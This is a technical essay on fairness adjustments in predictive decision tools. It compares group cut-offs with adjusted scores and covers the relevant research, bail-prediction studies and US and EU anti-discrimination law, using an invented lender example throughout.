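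In the *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*, Cowgill and Stevenson note that an adjustment could also work if decision-makers didn't know about it, or if the algorithm's advice changed what they wanted. Cowgill and Stevenson doubt that either exception applies to judges, who tend to have settled preferences and can read advocates' public statements about a tool. Biased records are a more important exception. If the police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group, a model that predicts arrests will predict crime inaccurately, and correcting it would help judges whatever their preferences.

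This is a theoretical argument, and it's hard to say how often people ignore a tool because of a fairness adjustment. They also ignore tools for other reasons, so an accurate, unadjusted prediction may still go unused. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes. The tool based its suggestions on the estimated benefit to each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

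### When separate cut-offs are enough

In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals and colleagues prove a theorem about which biases separate cut-offs can correct. Each person has an unobserved fair probability $p$ of the positive outcome and a score $S$, the best possible prediction from biased data. The theorem concerns optimal rules, meaning that no other rule improves the true positive rate or the true negative rate without worsening the other. When these rates are calculated with the fair probabilities, the optimal rules are those that apply a single cut-off to $p$.

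The question is whether an organisation that has only $S$ can reproduce these rules by giving each group its own cut-off. Goethals and colleagues prove that it can do so for every optimal rule if and only if, for almost any two people $x$ and $x'$ in the same group,

$$p(x)<p(x')\;\Rightarrow\;S(x)<S(x')$$

The bias may lower the scores of everyone in a group, even by different amounts, but it must not change their ranking within the group.

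If the bias has reversed the order of two sets of people, those with the higher fair probability $p$ have the lower scores $S$. A cut-off on $p$ between the two sets then selects the people with the lower scores and refuses the others, which no cut-off on $S$ can do. If the bias hasn't reversed anyone's order, $S$ rises with $p$ within the group, so every cut-off on $p$ corresponds to a cut-off on $S$.

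In their example, a model uses years of education to predict whether someone will have a high income. Women and men with the same education deserve the same chance of a high income, but because of discrimination a woman's recorded chance is 10% lower. A cut-off of 0.5 on the recorded scores therefore selects a woman only if her chance without discrimination would be at least 0.56. Lowering the cut-off for women to 0.45 corrects this completely, so retraining the model could not improve the decisions further.

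The lender's records could contain a bias that no cut-off can correct. Suppose one branch records late payers in group B as defaulters, which lowers the group's recorded repayment rate there by 40 percentage points, while another branch treats everyone alike. A group B applicant with a score of 0.3 from the harsh branch would have a 70% chance of repaying, and one with a score of 0.5 from the other branch would have a 50% chance. Any group B cut-off that admits the first applicant also admits the second, who is less likely to repay, so the lender has to correct the scores from the harsh branch.

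Goethals and colleagues conclude that if there is no bias of this kind, an organisation should use a training-time method only when the method improves the ranking within groups. Otherwise the organisation should keep the original ranking and set a separate cut-off for each group. Their experiments found that many training-time methods reorder people within groups, but these methods are usually offered without any claim that the original order was biased.

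An organisation can't use the theorem to work out which situation it is in, because nobody observes the fair probabilities. Someone has to find out how the records came about, for example by comparing the branches. Even when the order is right, the organisation must know the size of the bias to choose the cut-offs. Equal selection rates are the right target in the education example only because women and men are equally educated.

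The theorem also shows that part of the dispute is about terminology. Rambachan and colleagues' planner corrects for bias before applying any cut-off, which can change how people are ranked within a group. They count this correction as part of the decision rule, but a software developer would probably call it a change to the model.

### Deployers that can't or won't use separate cut-offs

Goethals and colleagues name two situations in which training-time methods may be preferable even if they rank people less well. The law may forbid treating otherwise identical people differently, or the organisation making the decisions may not know people's groups. In the second case, it can apply only one cut-off to unadjusted scores, so the lender's 30-point gap remains.

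A developer who has group data for training can still build a fairer model, but the model can adjust scores only through inputs that are correlated with group membership. Suppose 80% of group B and 20% of group A live in one district, and within each group, district is unrelated to repayment. If the model adds 0.2 to the score of everyone in that district, the lender with a cut-off of 0.6 approves 64% of group A and 54% of group B, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 10. The lender makes 600 loans, the same number as with separate cut-offs, but 24 of the 120 extra loans go to group A. Members of group B who live elsewhere get no benefit.

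Developers' access to group membership also affects the case for giving them other inputs. In an abstract for the conference session *Algorithmic Design for Social Decision Making* (Econometric Society, 2023), Liang, Lu and Mu study someone who controls a model's inputs while another party chooses the algorithm. If the algorithm may use group membership, everyone who controls the inputs would also allow any other input, even a potentially biased one such as a test score, but if it may not, some would prefer to ban the biased input. This partly explains why equity irrelevance fails when the law bans the use of group membership. A model that uses group membership can adjust for a biased test, but a model without that information may do better without the test.

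If a deployer knows people's groups but doesn't share the fairness aim, leaving the scores alone leaves the gap in selection rates in place. Adjusting the scores may not help either, because the deployer can use the same group data that would let it set separate cut-offs to undo the adjustment. Adjusted scores are most likely to work when the deployer either doesn't know people's groups or doesn't know about the adjustment. Relying on the deployer not knowing about the adjustment raises an ethical problem, because the deployer bears a loss that nobody asked it to accept. A rule about the deployer's decisions would be more open and would also change its incentives.

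Having to decide one case at a time is a weaker reason to change the scores, because a developer can calculate a cut-off for each group in advance and supply the cut-offs with the scores. Separate cut-offs aren't possible if a rule outside the deployer's control sets one for everybody, such as the 7.5% risk threshold for statins. Changing the scores is then the only way to change decisions for one group, but the threshold may no longer match the risk at which treatment is worthwhile.

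### Bail decisions in New York

The best argument for changing the predictions is that they are wrong. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied risk scores for defendants awaiting trial in New York City, using arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. The scores predicted misconduct before trial, meaning that the defendant failed to appear in court or was arrested again. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants.

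Arnold and colleagues compare defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning what they would do if released. Their measure of discrimination is $\Delta$ in the regression

$$\hat Y=\alpha+\Delta G+\varphi Y^*+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat Y$ is the risk score, $G$ is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and $Y^*$ is misconduct potential. This is close to equalised odds, applied to average scores instead of labels. A conventional model with 12 inputs, such as prior convictions and the current charge, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential.

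Because the model is linear, they can trace this gap to individual inputs:

$$\Delta=\sum_k\Gamma_k\beta_k$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the model's weight on input $k$, and $\Gamma_k$ is the racial difference in that input among defendants with the same misconduct potential. For example, if police and prosecutors had treated Black people more harshly in the past, Black defendants would have more convictions than equally risky white defendants. Arnold and colleagues subtract $\Gamma_k$ from each Black defendant's value for input $k$ and then refit the model, which makes the gap $\Delta$ zero.

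A more common method removes all correlation between the inputs and race. It subtracts the full average difference between the groups, which is

$$D_k=\Gamma_k+\rho_k\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the misconduct rates of Black and white defendants, and $\rho_k$ is how strongly the input goes with misconduct at a given race. The second term reflects a difference in risk, so removing it goes too far. In an earlier abstract for the same Econometric Society session, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull report that this method did overcorrect in the New York data, because misconduct risk was correlated with race.

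The lender would overcorrect in the same way if it raised group B's scores by 16 points, so that both groups averaged 0.62. Before the change, group A's repayers scored 13 points higher on average than group B's, and its defaulters scored 10 points higher. After it, group B's repayers would be 3 points ahead and its defaulters about 6.

The example also shows a problem with Arnold and colleagues' measure, which would count the lender's original scores as discriminatory even though they were calibrated within both groups. Like the gaps in error rates, the gap it measures can arise without any error in the inputs, and the calculation provides no way to distinguish such a gap from one caused by biased policing. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a model that doesn't discriminate by their definition will generally still be biased by some other definition.

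Arnold and colleagues also had to deal with missing outcomes, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released at least 85% of defendants. The researchers compared misconduct rates across judges and extrapolated to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Their final model had no racial gap and a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional model's, a combination they describe as rare.

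However, the gain in accuracy came from the correction for missing outcomes, which alone lowered the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The study is good evidence for fixing the missing data, but not for the claim that fairness adjustments make predictions more accurate. It suggests that this fairness adjustment reduces accuracy only slightly in New York.

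The study by Arnold and colleagues also does not show that changing the inputs is better than changing the decision. Subtracting the gap from Black defendants' finished scores was about as accurate as changing the inputs, and for release decisions it is equivalent to using a separate cut-off. The study estimates missing outcomes but does not correct for bias in rearrests, so if the police are quicker to arrest Black defendants, the corrected scores will still be too high for them.

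### What the law allows

The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which followed the dispute over aptitude tests for job seekers, forbids US employers to alter employment test results or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the lender's scores were a hiring test, it would be illegal either to add 0.2 to group B's scores or to lower group B's cut-off to 0.4. Adjusting the decision instead of the finished score therefore makes no difference under this law.

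The same Act wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, which is liability for a practice that disadvantages a group without good business reason, even if the employer didn't intend it. Makers of hiring tests then had a reason to narrow gaps in selection rates but couldn't do so in the simplest way. They could still change the test before anyone took it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results, but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

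This gives vendors a reason to drop inputs, retrain, or choose among several models before any applicant has a score. Pymetrics, which tests its models against the 80% rule before release, fits this pattern. The statistical drawback is that such a model can't use group membership when it scores people, so it has to rely on other inputs, as in the district example. The legal advantage is uncertain. Arnold and colleagues note that conventional models may face claims of disparate impact, while their corrected model may face claims of unequal treatment because it uses race explicitly.

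US policy on disparate impact has changed quickly. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give up this kind of liability as far as possible, and much of the government followed in 2026:

- In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. As Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, it would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job.
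- The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. By October it was also close to withdrawing the hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
- The Transportation and Education Departments rescinded disparate-impact rules, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
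- The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing such cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* gives its reasons, which are that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

Agencies can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. That could change, because the Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect employment law. None of these changes lifts the 1991 ban on group-based scores and cut-offs. Employers now face less risk from federal agencies if they leave a gap in selection rates, and possibly more risk if they close it in a way that looks race-based, even during model training.

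European Union law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The discrimination need not be intentional. But the EU's Court of Justice has limited preferences based on group membership. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer also considered each man's circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that favoured less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. A lower cut-off for one group looks more like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, although neither case involved an algorithm.

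The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not give deployers the same permission, so adjustment was easier for developers than for deployers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers.

### Judging by decisions and outcomes

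Some researchers think both sides of this dispute pay too much attention to the algorithm. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organisation and its staff, so changing a model's statistics may do little for the people it affects. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, for instance, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions in response more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges.

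Narayanan also criticises researchers for avoiding the question of how many people to select. A well-known simulation study found that better predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, but it left the choice between these to society. Stevenson and Mayson tried to answer the question by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. If that is right, the best selection rate for detention based on these tools is close to zero, and equalising the rate between groups matters little.

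Capacity may also be less fixed than it is in models like that of Rambachan and colleagues. Narayanan points out that a welfare agency could help more people with some of the money it spends on data and prediction. Under some conditions this does more good, even if the agency gets slightly worse at finding those in greatest need.

Liu, Raji and colleagues want researchers to treat introducing a model as a policy change and to measure its effect on decisions and outcomes, with experiments where possible. Their examples show that similar tools can have different results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout found weak or no effects.

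Outcome studies would show things that scores and selection rates can't, such as whether the lender's 120 extra borrowers are better off overall, given that half of them default. But these studies take years, and a result from one deployer may not hold for another. Deployers would also still have to choose between adjusting scores and adjusting cut-offs. If anything, outcome studies are a reason to keep the two separate, since a deployer that keeps its scores fixed while changing its cut-offs can more easily see which change affected the outcomes.

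### The assumptions that decide

Most of the disagreement comes down to who knows people's groups, who wants the adjustment and what is wrong with the data:

| Situation | Separate cut-offs | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer knows groups and wants parity | Work, and show what parity costs | Work, but hide the cost |
| Deployer knows groups and doesn't want parity | It won't use them | It can undo them if it knows about them |
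| Deployer doesn't know groups | Impossible | Can work, but only partly if the model must rely on other inputs |
| Biased records have changed the order within a group | Can't fully correct the bias | Can, if someone knows where the errors are |
| US employment test | Illegal | Illegal for finished scores, less clear for changes made in training |

Nearly everyone accepts changing a prediction to correct a known error. Cowgill and Stevenson make an exception for such corrections, and Rambachan and colleagues' planner makes them before applying a cut-off. The choice is harder when the prediction is accurate and the organisation still wants more equal decisions. Separate cut-offs are better if the law permits them and the deployer has group data, because the deployer can change them when its costs or capacity change. An adjusted model makes most sense for a deployer that has no group data,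 but that deployer can't check for itself whether the adjustment still works.

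## Comparing adjusted models on equal terms

Before adjusting a score or a cut-off, an organisation needs to know how the adjustment will affect accuracy. Researchers usually show this on a plot, with accuracy on one axis, the gap between groups on the other and one point per method. Methods with high accuracy and a small gap look best, but each method selects a different number of people, and selecting more or fewer people changes the accuracy of any model, adjusted or not. Such comparisons, which Goethals and colleagues call "apples to oranges" in *Reranking Individuals*, therefore mix the effect of selecting a different number of people with the effect of selecting different people.

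### Number and choice of people

The invented lender can reach parity at any number of loans. The table below compares parity at three loan totals with the unadjusted rule. Precision is the share of borrowers who repay. The last column gives the highest precision the lender could reach with the same number of loans if it ignored groups.

| Rule | Loans | Accuracy | Precision | Best precision for that many loans |
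|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 480 | 72.4% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Parity | 300 | 65.2% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Parity | 480 | 69.5% | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| Parity | 600 | 72.4% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Parity at 600 loans leaves accuracy unchanged and lowers precision by 5.9 points. Parity at 300 loans lowers accuracy by 7.2 points and raises precision by 5.5 points. All of these differences come from the number of loans. An unadjusted lender with money for 600 loans would also get 440 of them repaid. It would allocate the last 120 by lottery among applicants who score 0.5, whereas parity gives those loans to members of group B. At 300 loans, parity does the same with 80 loans for applicants who score 0.7.

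Parity makes the lender refuse better applicants only at 480 loans, where it replaces 72 people in group A who score 0.7 with 72 people in group B who score 0.5. Each swap loses 0.2 repaid loans on average, so the lender loses 14.4 repaid loans in total. This is the loss that parity itself causes for this lender, and a plot of only the 600-loan version would leave it out.

To separate the two effects in general, let $M_0(r)$ be the unadjusted model's accuracy or precision at overall selection rate $r$, and $M_1(r')$ the adjusted model's at its own rate $r'$. Then

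$$M_1(r')-M_0(r)=\underbrace{M_0(r')-M_0(r)}_{\text{different number}}+\underbrace{M_1(r')-M_0(r')}_{\text{different people}}$$

When the number of people selected is fixed, precision determines both accuracy and recall (another name for the true positive rate), as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. The three measures therefore always rank two models in the same order, so the choice between them matters much less. If an adjustment loses $\Delta$ correct selections among $k$ people selected from a population of $N$ with base rate $\pi$, precision falls by $\Delta/k$, recall by $\Delta/(\pi N)$ and accuracy by $2\Delta/N$. For the lender at 480 loans, these falls are 3.0, 2.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

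Some organisations can offset the loss from parity by changing their capacity. Under parity, the lender would need to make about 503 loans to get 380 repaid, as before. To keep its original precision of 79.2%, it would have to make only about 396. Goethals and colleagues suggest in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that a hospital might expand screening to keep its detection rate, or a university might admit fewer students to keep their average quality.

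### The matched-rate procedure

To compare models at the same selection rate, an evaluator needs each model's scores, each person's group and outcome, and two datasets that the models haven't seen. The steps below follow *Resource-constrained Fairness*, which uses them to compare an unadjusted model with one that applies group cut-offs to the same scores. They also work for comparing several models.

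1. Fix the capacity as a share $r$ of all people.
2. On the first set (the validation data), find the group cut-offs that satisfy the fairness criterion and select a share $r$ overall. For demographic parity, select the top $r$ of each group. For equal opportunity, try different true positive rates, find the cut-offs that give each group that rate, and keep the rate at which the total comes closest to $r$ without exceeding it.
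3. Apply the result to the second set (the test data). Carrying over each group's share of the places, instead of the cut-offs, keeps the total exactly at capacity.
4. Select the same number of test cases from the unadjusted model with a single cut-off. The difference in precision is the cost of the adjustment at this capacity. Report the gap that remains between the groups as well, because cut-offs that satisfy equal opportunity on one set won't satisfy it exactly on another.
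5. Repeat for other capacities that the deployer might have.

For the lender, the last step gives these results:

| Loans | Repaid, unadjusted | Repaid under parity | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | none |
| 220 | 198 | 188 | 4.4 points |
| 300 | 254 | 254 | none |
| 480 | 380 | 366 | 3.0 points |
| 600 | 440 | 440 | none |
| 720 | 500 | 490 | 1.3 points |
| 800 | 524 | 524 | none |

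The loss from parity keeps returning to zero because so many applicants share a score. With continuous scores, it would vary more smoothly and would rarely be exactly zero. But real losses also depend on capacity, so a single figure for the loss is incomplete without the number of people selected.

A model adjusted during training also needs the group cut-offs. In one of their projects, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model with a constraint on false negative rates and then selected the 500 highest-scoring people. This selection was no fairer than the top 500 from an unconstrained model, and much less fair than a selection made with group cut-offs.

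Some methods, such as randomly flipping labels, produce no new scores, so an evaluator can't adjust them to select a chosen number of people. The evaluator can still count how many people such a method selected and compare the method with the unadjusted model when that model selects the same number.

Small groups make the second step unreliable. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best model for each racial group separately. Only about 11% of people in the data were Hispanic, and the model that looked best for them on the validation data tended to do worse on later data, so the procedure gave them too few places to reach equal recall. Choosing one model for everyone worked better, but the two approaches became comparable when the researchers resampled the data so that more than about 20% of people were Hispanic.

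### What parity costs at a fixed capacity

When the total is fixed, every adjustment is a series of swaps, in which one person loses a place and another gains it. Goethals and colleagues use this to limit the possible cost. If a share $p$ of the population loses a place, the adjustment can lose at most $pN$ correct selections, so recall can fall by at most $p/\pi$. The share $p$ can't exceed the selection rate $r$, because nobody else has a place to lose. It also can't exceed $1-r$, because nobody else can gain one. With two groups, and swaps that only go from one to the other, it can't exceed the smaller group's share $g$ either. Therefore

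$$\text{loss of recall}\le\frac{\min(r,\,1-r,\,g)}{\pi}$$

The loss in recall must be small when the organisation selects almost nobody or almost everybody, or when one group is tiny. Otherwise, the bound is very loose. For the lender at 480 loans, the bound is 72 points, while the actual loss is 2.6 points.

(For accuracy, the paper gives $p$ as the limit. It should be $2p$, since swapping a repayer for a defaulter turns two correct labels into two wrong ones.)

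The bound does not limit how far precision can fall at low selection rates. If an organisation has only ten places, ten bad swaps would reduce its precision from 100% to zero while barely changing accuracy in a large population.

Goethals and colleagues then measured the cost on six datasets, at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. Four of the datasets appeared in the earlier experiments. The others contain images. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing earrings, with men as the disadvantaged group. In Fitzpatrick17K it is to detect skin cancer, with dark-skinned patients as the disadvantaged group. Averaged over all selection rates, the results were:

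| Dataset | Difference in base rates | Disadvantaged group's share | Precision lost, parity | Precision lost, equal opportunity | Average capacity where parity costs precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19 points | 33% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points | 22% |
| COMPAS | 25 points | 60% | 2.6 points | 1.4 points | 33% |
| Dutch Census | 30 points | 50% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points | 46% |
| Law Admission | 20 points | 16% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 70% |
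| CelebA | 30 points | 39% | 6.9 points | 0.9 points | 19% |
| Fitzpatrick17K | 4 points | 32% | 0.1 points | 0.0 points | too small to tell |

The last column is derived from the paper's average losses and isn't in the paper itself. At any selection rate $r$, the loss of accuracy is $2r$ times the loss of precision, so half the ratio of average accuracy loss to average precision loss gives the average selection rate, weighted by the precision lost at each rate. These percentages are approximate, especially for Law Admission, because the published figures are rounded. They are consistent with the paper's curves, in which the loss from parity peaks at low selection rates on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, at medium rates on Dutch Census and at high rates on Law Admission. On Fitzpatrick17K the loss also peaks at low rates, but it is tiny throughout.

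So a hospital or employer that selects 5% of people can't rely on these averages. It should expect to lose more than 2.5 points on Adult and would probably lose almost nothing on Law Admission.

Goethals and colleagues changed one property of the Adult dataset at a time to find out what determines how much precision a model loses when its selection rates are equalised. The loss shrank when they reduced the difference in base rates or removed part of the disadvantaged group. It also shrank when they added random noise to everyone's features, which made the model worse. If a model can hardly tell good candidates from bad ones, replacing one candidate with another barely lowers its precision. A small loss is therefore no evidence that a model is good, and someone comparing two models should look at the precision that remains after the adjustment as well as the precision lost.

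At the other extreme is a perfect model. Goethals and colleagues write that its largest cost would equal the difference in base rates, but this doesn't hold in general. When the number of places equals the number of positive cases, which is where the cost peaks, the loss of precision is

$$\frac{w_A\,w_B\,(\pi_A-\pi_B)}{\pi}$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the population and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are their base rates. For the lender, this is 6.9 points, although its base rates differ by 16. CelebA had the best model of the six, with an AUC of 0.957, and one of the largest differences in base rates, which may be why its cost was so high.

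### Four public programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied three projects with government agencies and a fourth with public data, all with a fixed number of places:

| Project | Places | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Inspections of rental housing for serious violations, San Jose | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
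| Support for students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | 25% | Over-age students and others |
| Help for school fundraising projects at risk of failing, United States | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

They chose each group's number of places on one period's data and tested the result on a later period, which is closer to real use than a random split. Before the adjustment, recall differed a lot between groups. In the jail project, it was at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people. Group cut-offs brought the ratio of recall between groups close to one, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four projects. In the jail project, the result held for every number of places they tried.

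Rodolfa and colleagues also report that none of the differences in precision was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. This is weak evidence on its own, because each project had only 5 to 10 test periods, so a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. The small size of the measured differences is better evidence that little precision was lost.

The two studies mostly agree when compared on the same criterion. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall rather than selection rates. On the six datasets, the average loss was 1.4 points or less under equal opportunity, which also equalises recall. The losses of 2 to 7 points on four of those datasets occurred under parity, which equalises selection rates. Equal opportunity usually needs fewer swaps because it lets the group with the higher base rate keep a higher selection rate. For example, the lender with 480 loans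 would approve about 50% of group A and 45% of group B under equal opportunity, and would lose 2.5 points of precision instead of the 3.0 lost under parity.

They differ more on why the loss of precision is small. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that having few places helps. When an organisation selects only a few people, most of those near the cut-off in either group are positive cases, so swapping them loses little precision. Goethals and colleagues found this only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. With calibrated scores, each swap reduces the expected number of positive cases selected by the difference between the two people's scores, which is small if both groups have plenty of people near the top of the scale. The lender can equalise selection rates at 100 loans without losing precision because each group has enough applicants with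 a score of 0.9. At 220 loans, group B has run out of them, and parity reduces precision more than at any other capacity in the table.

At least two of the public programmes meet the condition. El Salvador could support about 3% of students, and about 25% drop out. San Jose's list covered about 11% of the properties, and 43% had violations. An organisation whose places are less scarce, or one that wants equal selection rates, can't assume that the loss of accuracy will be negligible.

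### When one group is harder to predict

Equal opportunity isn't always the criterion that loses fewer correct selections. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study the case where a model can identify the best candidates in one group but not in the other. They prove that equal opportunity can then give most of the places to the second group, and that there is no limit to how many correct selections can be lost as a result.

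Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 in each group would benefit from a programme with 100 places. The model identifies all 100 in the first group but gives everyone in the second group a score of 0.1. Without a fairness constraint, all the places go to people in the first group who would benefit. Equal opportunity gives about 9 places to the first group and 91 to the second, because it takes about 91 random choices from the second group to find 9 people who would benefit. Only about 18 places then go to people who would benefit. If 10 people in each group would benefit and the programme had 10 places, equal opportunity would keep only about 2% of the correct selections made without the constraint.

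Equal selection rates do much better here. Giving 50 places to each group produces about 55 correct selections. With two groups of equal size, equal rates always keep at least half of the correct selections, because the group that loses places keeps at least half of its original places, and these go to its best candidates.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two criteria with similar guarantees. The first, proportional fairness, maximises

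$$\sum_g w_g\log P(\hat Y=1,\,Y=1\mid G=g)$$

The logarithm heavily penalises leaving a group with almost no correct selections, but the reward for further gains shrinks. With two groups of equal size, this criterion also keeps at least half of the correct selections. The second criterion changes the denominator in equal opportunity from the number of people in a group who would benefit to the number of them the organisation could expect to reach if it gave that group every place. In the example this is 100 people in the first group and 10 in the second, so the criterion gives each group 50 places. With $m$ groups it keeps at least $1/m$ of the correct selections.

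These are worst-case results, which Bachmat and Livni Navon illustrate with simulated scores. None of the six datasets produced results this extreme, and equal opportunity reduced performance less than parity on all of them. But the same mechanism appeared when Goethals and colleagues added noise only to the disadvantaged group's data in Adult. The performance loss grew under both criteria, and much faster under equal opportunity. An organisation with poor records on one group has reason to compute the loss under both criteria before choosing.

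### AUC as an alternative

In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals and colleagues recommend comparing models on AUC, both overall and within each group, to avoid the problem of different selection rates. The deployer would then choose cut-offs to suit its fairness criterion and capacity.

Their results on the Adult dataset show why AUC is useful. Learned fair representations had higher accuracy than reject option classification (76.6% against 72.8%) but a much lower AUC (0.62 against 0.84). Reject option classification was less accurate because of its cut-offs, which a deployer can change, but a deployer can't fix the poor ranking that gave learned fair representations its low AUC. AUC within groups also shows when retraining has helped. Adversarial debiasing raised it from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men, although these are single runs of untuned models.

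Overall AUC is harder to interpret because the fairness adjustment itself lowers it. If the lender ranks applicants by their percentile within their own group, it selects from each group at the same rate at every capacity. Overall AUC then falls from 0.801 to 0.784, although the AUC within each group stays the same.

Goethals and colleagues cite Hand's *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) for the claim that AUC allows an objective comparison. The paper does list objectivity among AUC's merits, but its main argument is that AUC is "fundamentally incoherent". The best cut-off for a model depends on how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. If nobody knows this ratio, an evaluator can average the loss over many possible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Hand shows that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but with weights that depend on the model's own distribution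 of scores. Comparing two lending models by AUC is then like assuming that a default is more serious under one model than under the other. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model.

In reply, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUC as a summary of performance across cut-offs. Hand's own paper contains an interpretation that suits organisations with limited places. If every selection rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, then

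$$\text{average recall}=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

For the lender, average recall over all selection rates is 0.278 + 0.444 × 0.80, or about 63%. On a given dataset, comparing models by AUC is therefore the same as comparing their recall at matched selection rates, averaged over all rates. The selection rates are weighted the same way for every model, so Hand's objection doesn't apply to this interpretation.

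The average can mislead because it weights a lender that approves 99% of applicants the same as one that approves 48%. The fall in AUC from 0.801 to 0.784 corresponds to an average loss of 0.8 points of recall, but a lender making 480 loans loses 2.6 points under parity.

Two models with almost the same AUC can also perform very differently at the capacity where they will be used. Imagine two cruder versions of the lender's model. One can't distinguish applicants who score 0.9 from those who score 0.7, and the other can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.5. Both have an AUC of 0.78. If the lender makes 480 loans, 380 are repaid using the first model and 355 using the second. If it makes 220 loans, 174 are repaid using the first and 198 using the second.

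AUC is also a poor guide to how often a positive prediction is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines predictions of rare violence, estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% if half the people have the outcome, 25% if a tenth do and 10% if 3% do. Two deployers with different populations could therefore see the same AUC but very different error rates among the people they select.

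Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues conclude in *The Misuse of AUC* (2023) that AUC is often not a valid way to assess high-stakes risk tools, partly because it leaves out cut-offs, class balance and protected groups, and so hides choices that belong to policymakers. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) replies that many of these criticisms would apply to any single metric. That seems fair, and accuracy at a default cut-off is worse in most of these respects. AUC within groups is a reasonable way to choose between rankings when nobody knows how many people the deployer will select. If the deployer can give even a rough range, such as 400 to 600 loans, precision at matched selection rates over that range is more informative.

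### Matching models on fairness

Another approach is to compare models at the same level of fairness instead of the same number of people. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) did this on a large scale to find out whether newer fairness methods beat separate cut-offs for each group. The paper identifies two reasons why earlier comparisons were unfair. Researchers usually required group cut-offs to close the gap between groups completely, while many other methods left part of it in place, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. Some methods also started from a better underlying model, which gave them an advantage unrelated to fairness.

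Cruz and Hardt solve the second problem by "unprocessing". They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose the group cut-offs that maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then take the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjust its cut-offs again, this time with a limit on the violation of equalised odds. The violation is the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Varying this limit gives a curve of the best accuracy at each level of fairness, and they can compare every other method with the point on the curve that has the same violation.

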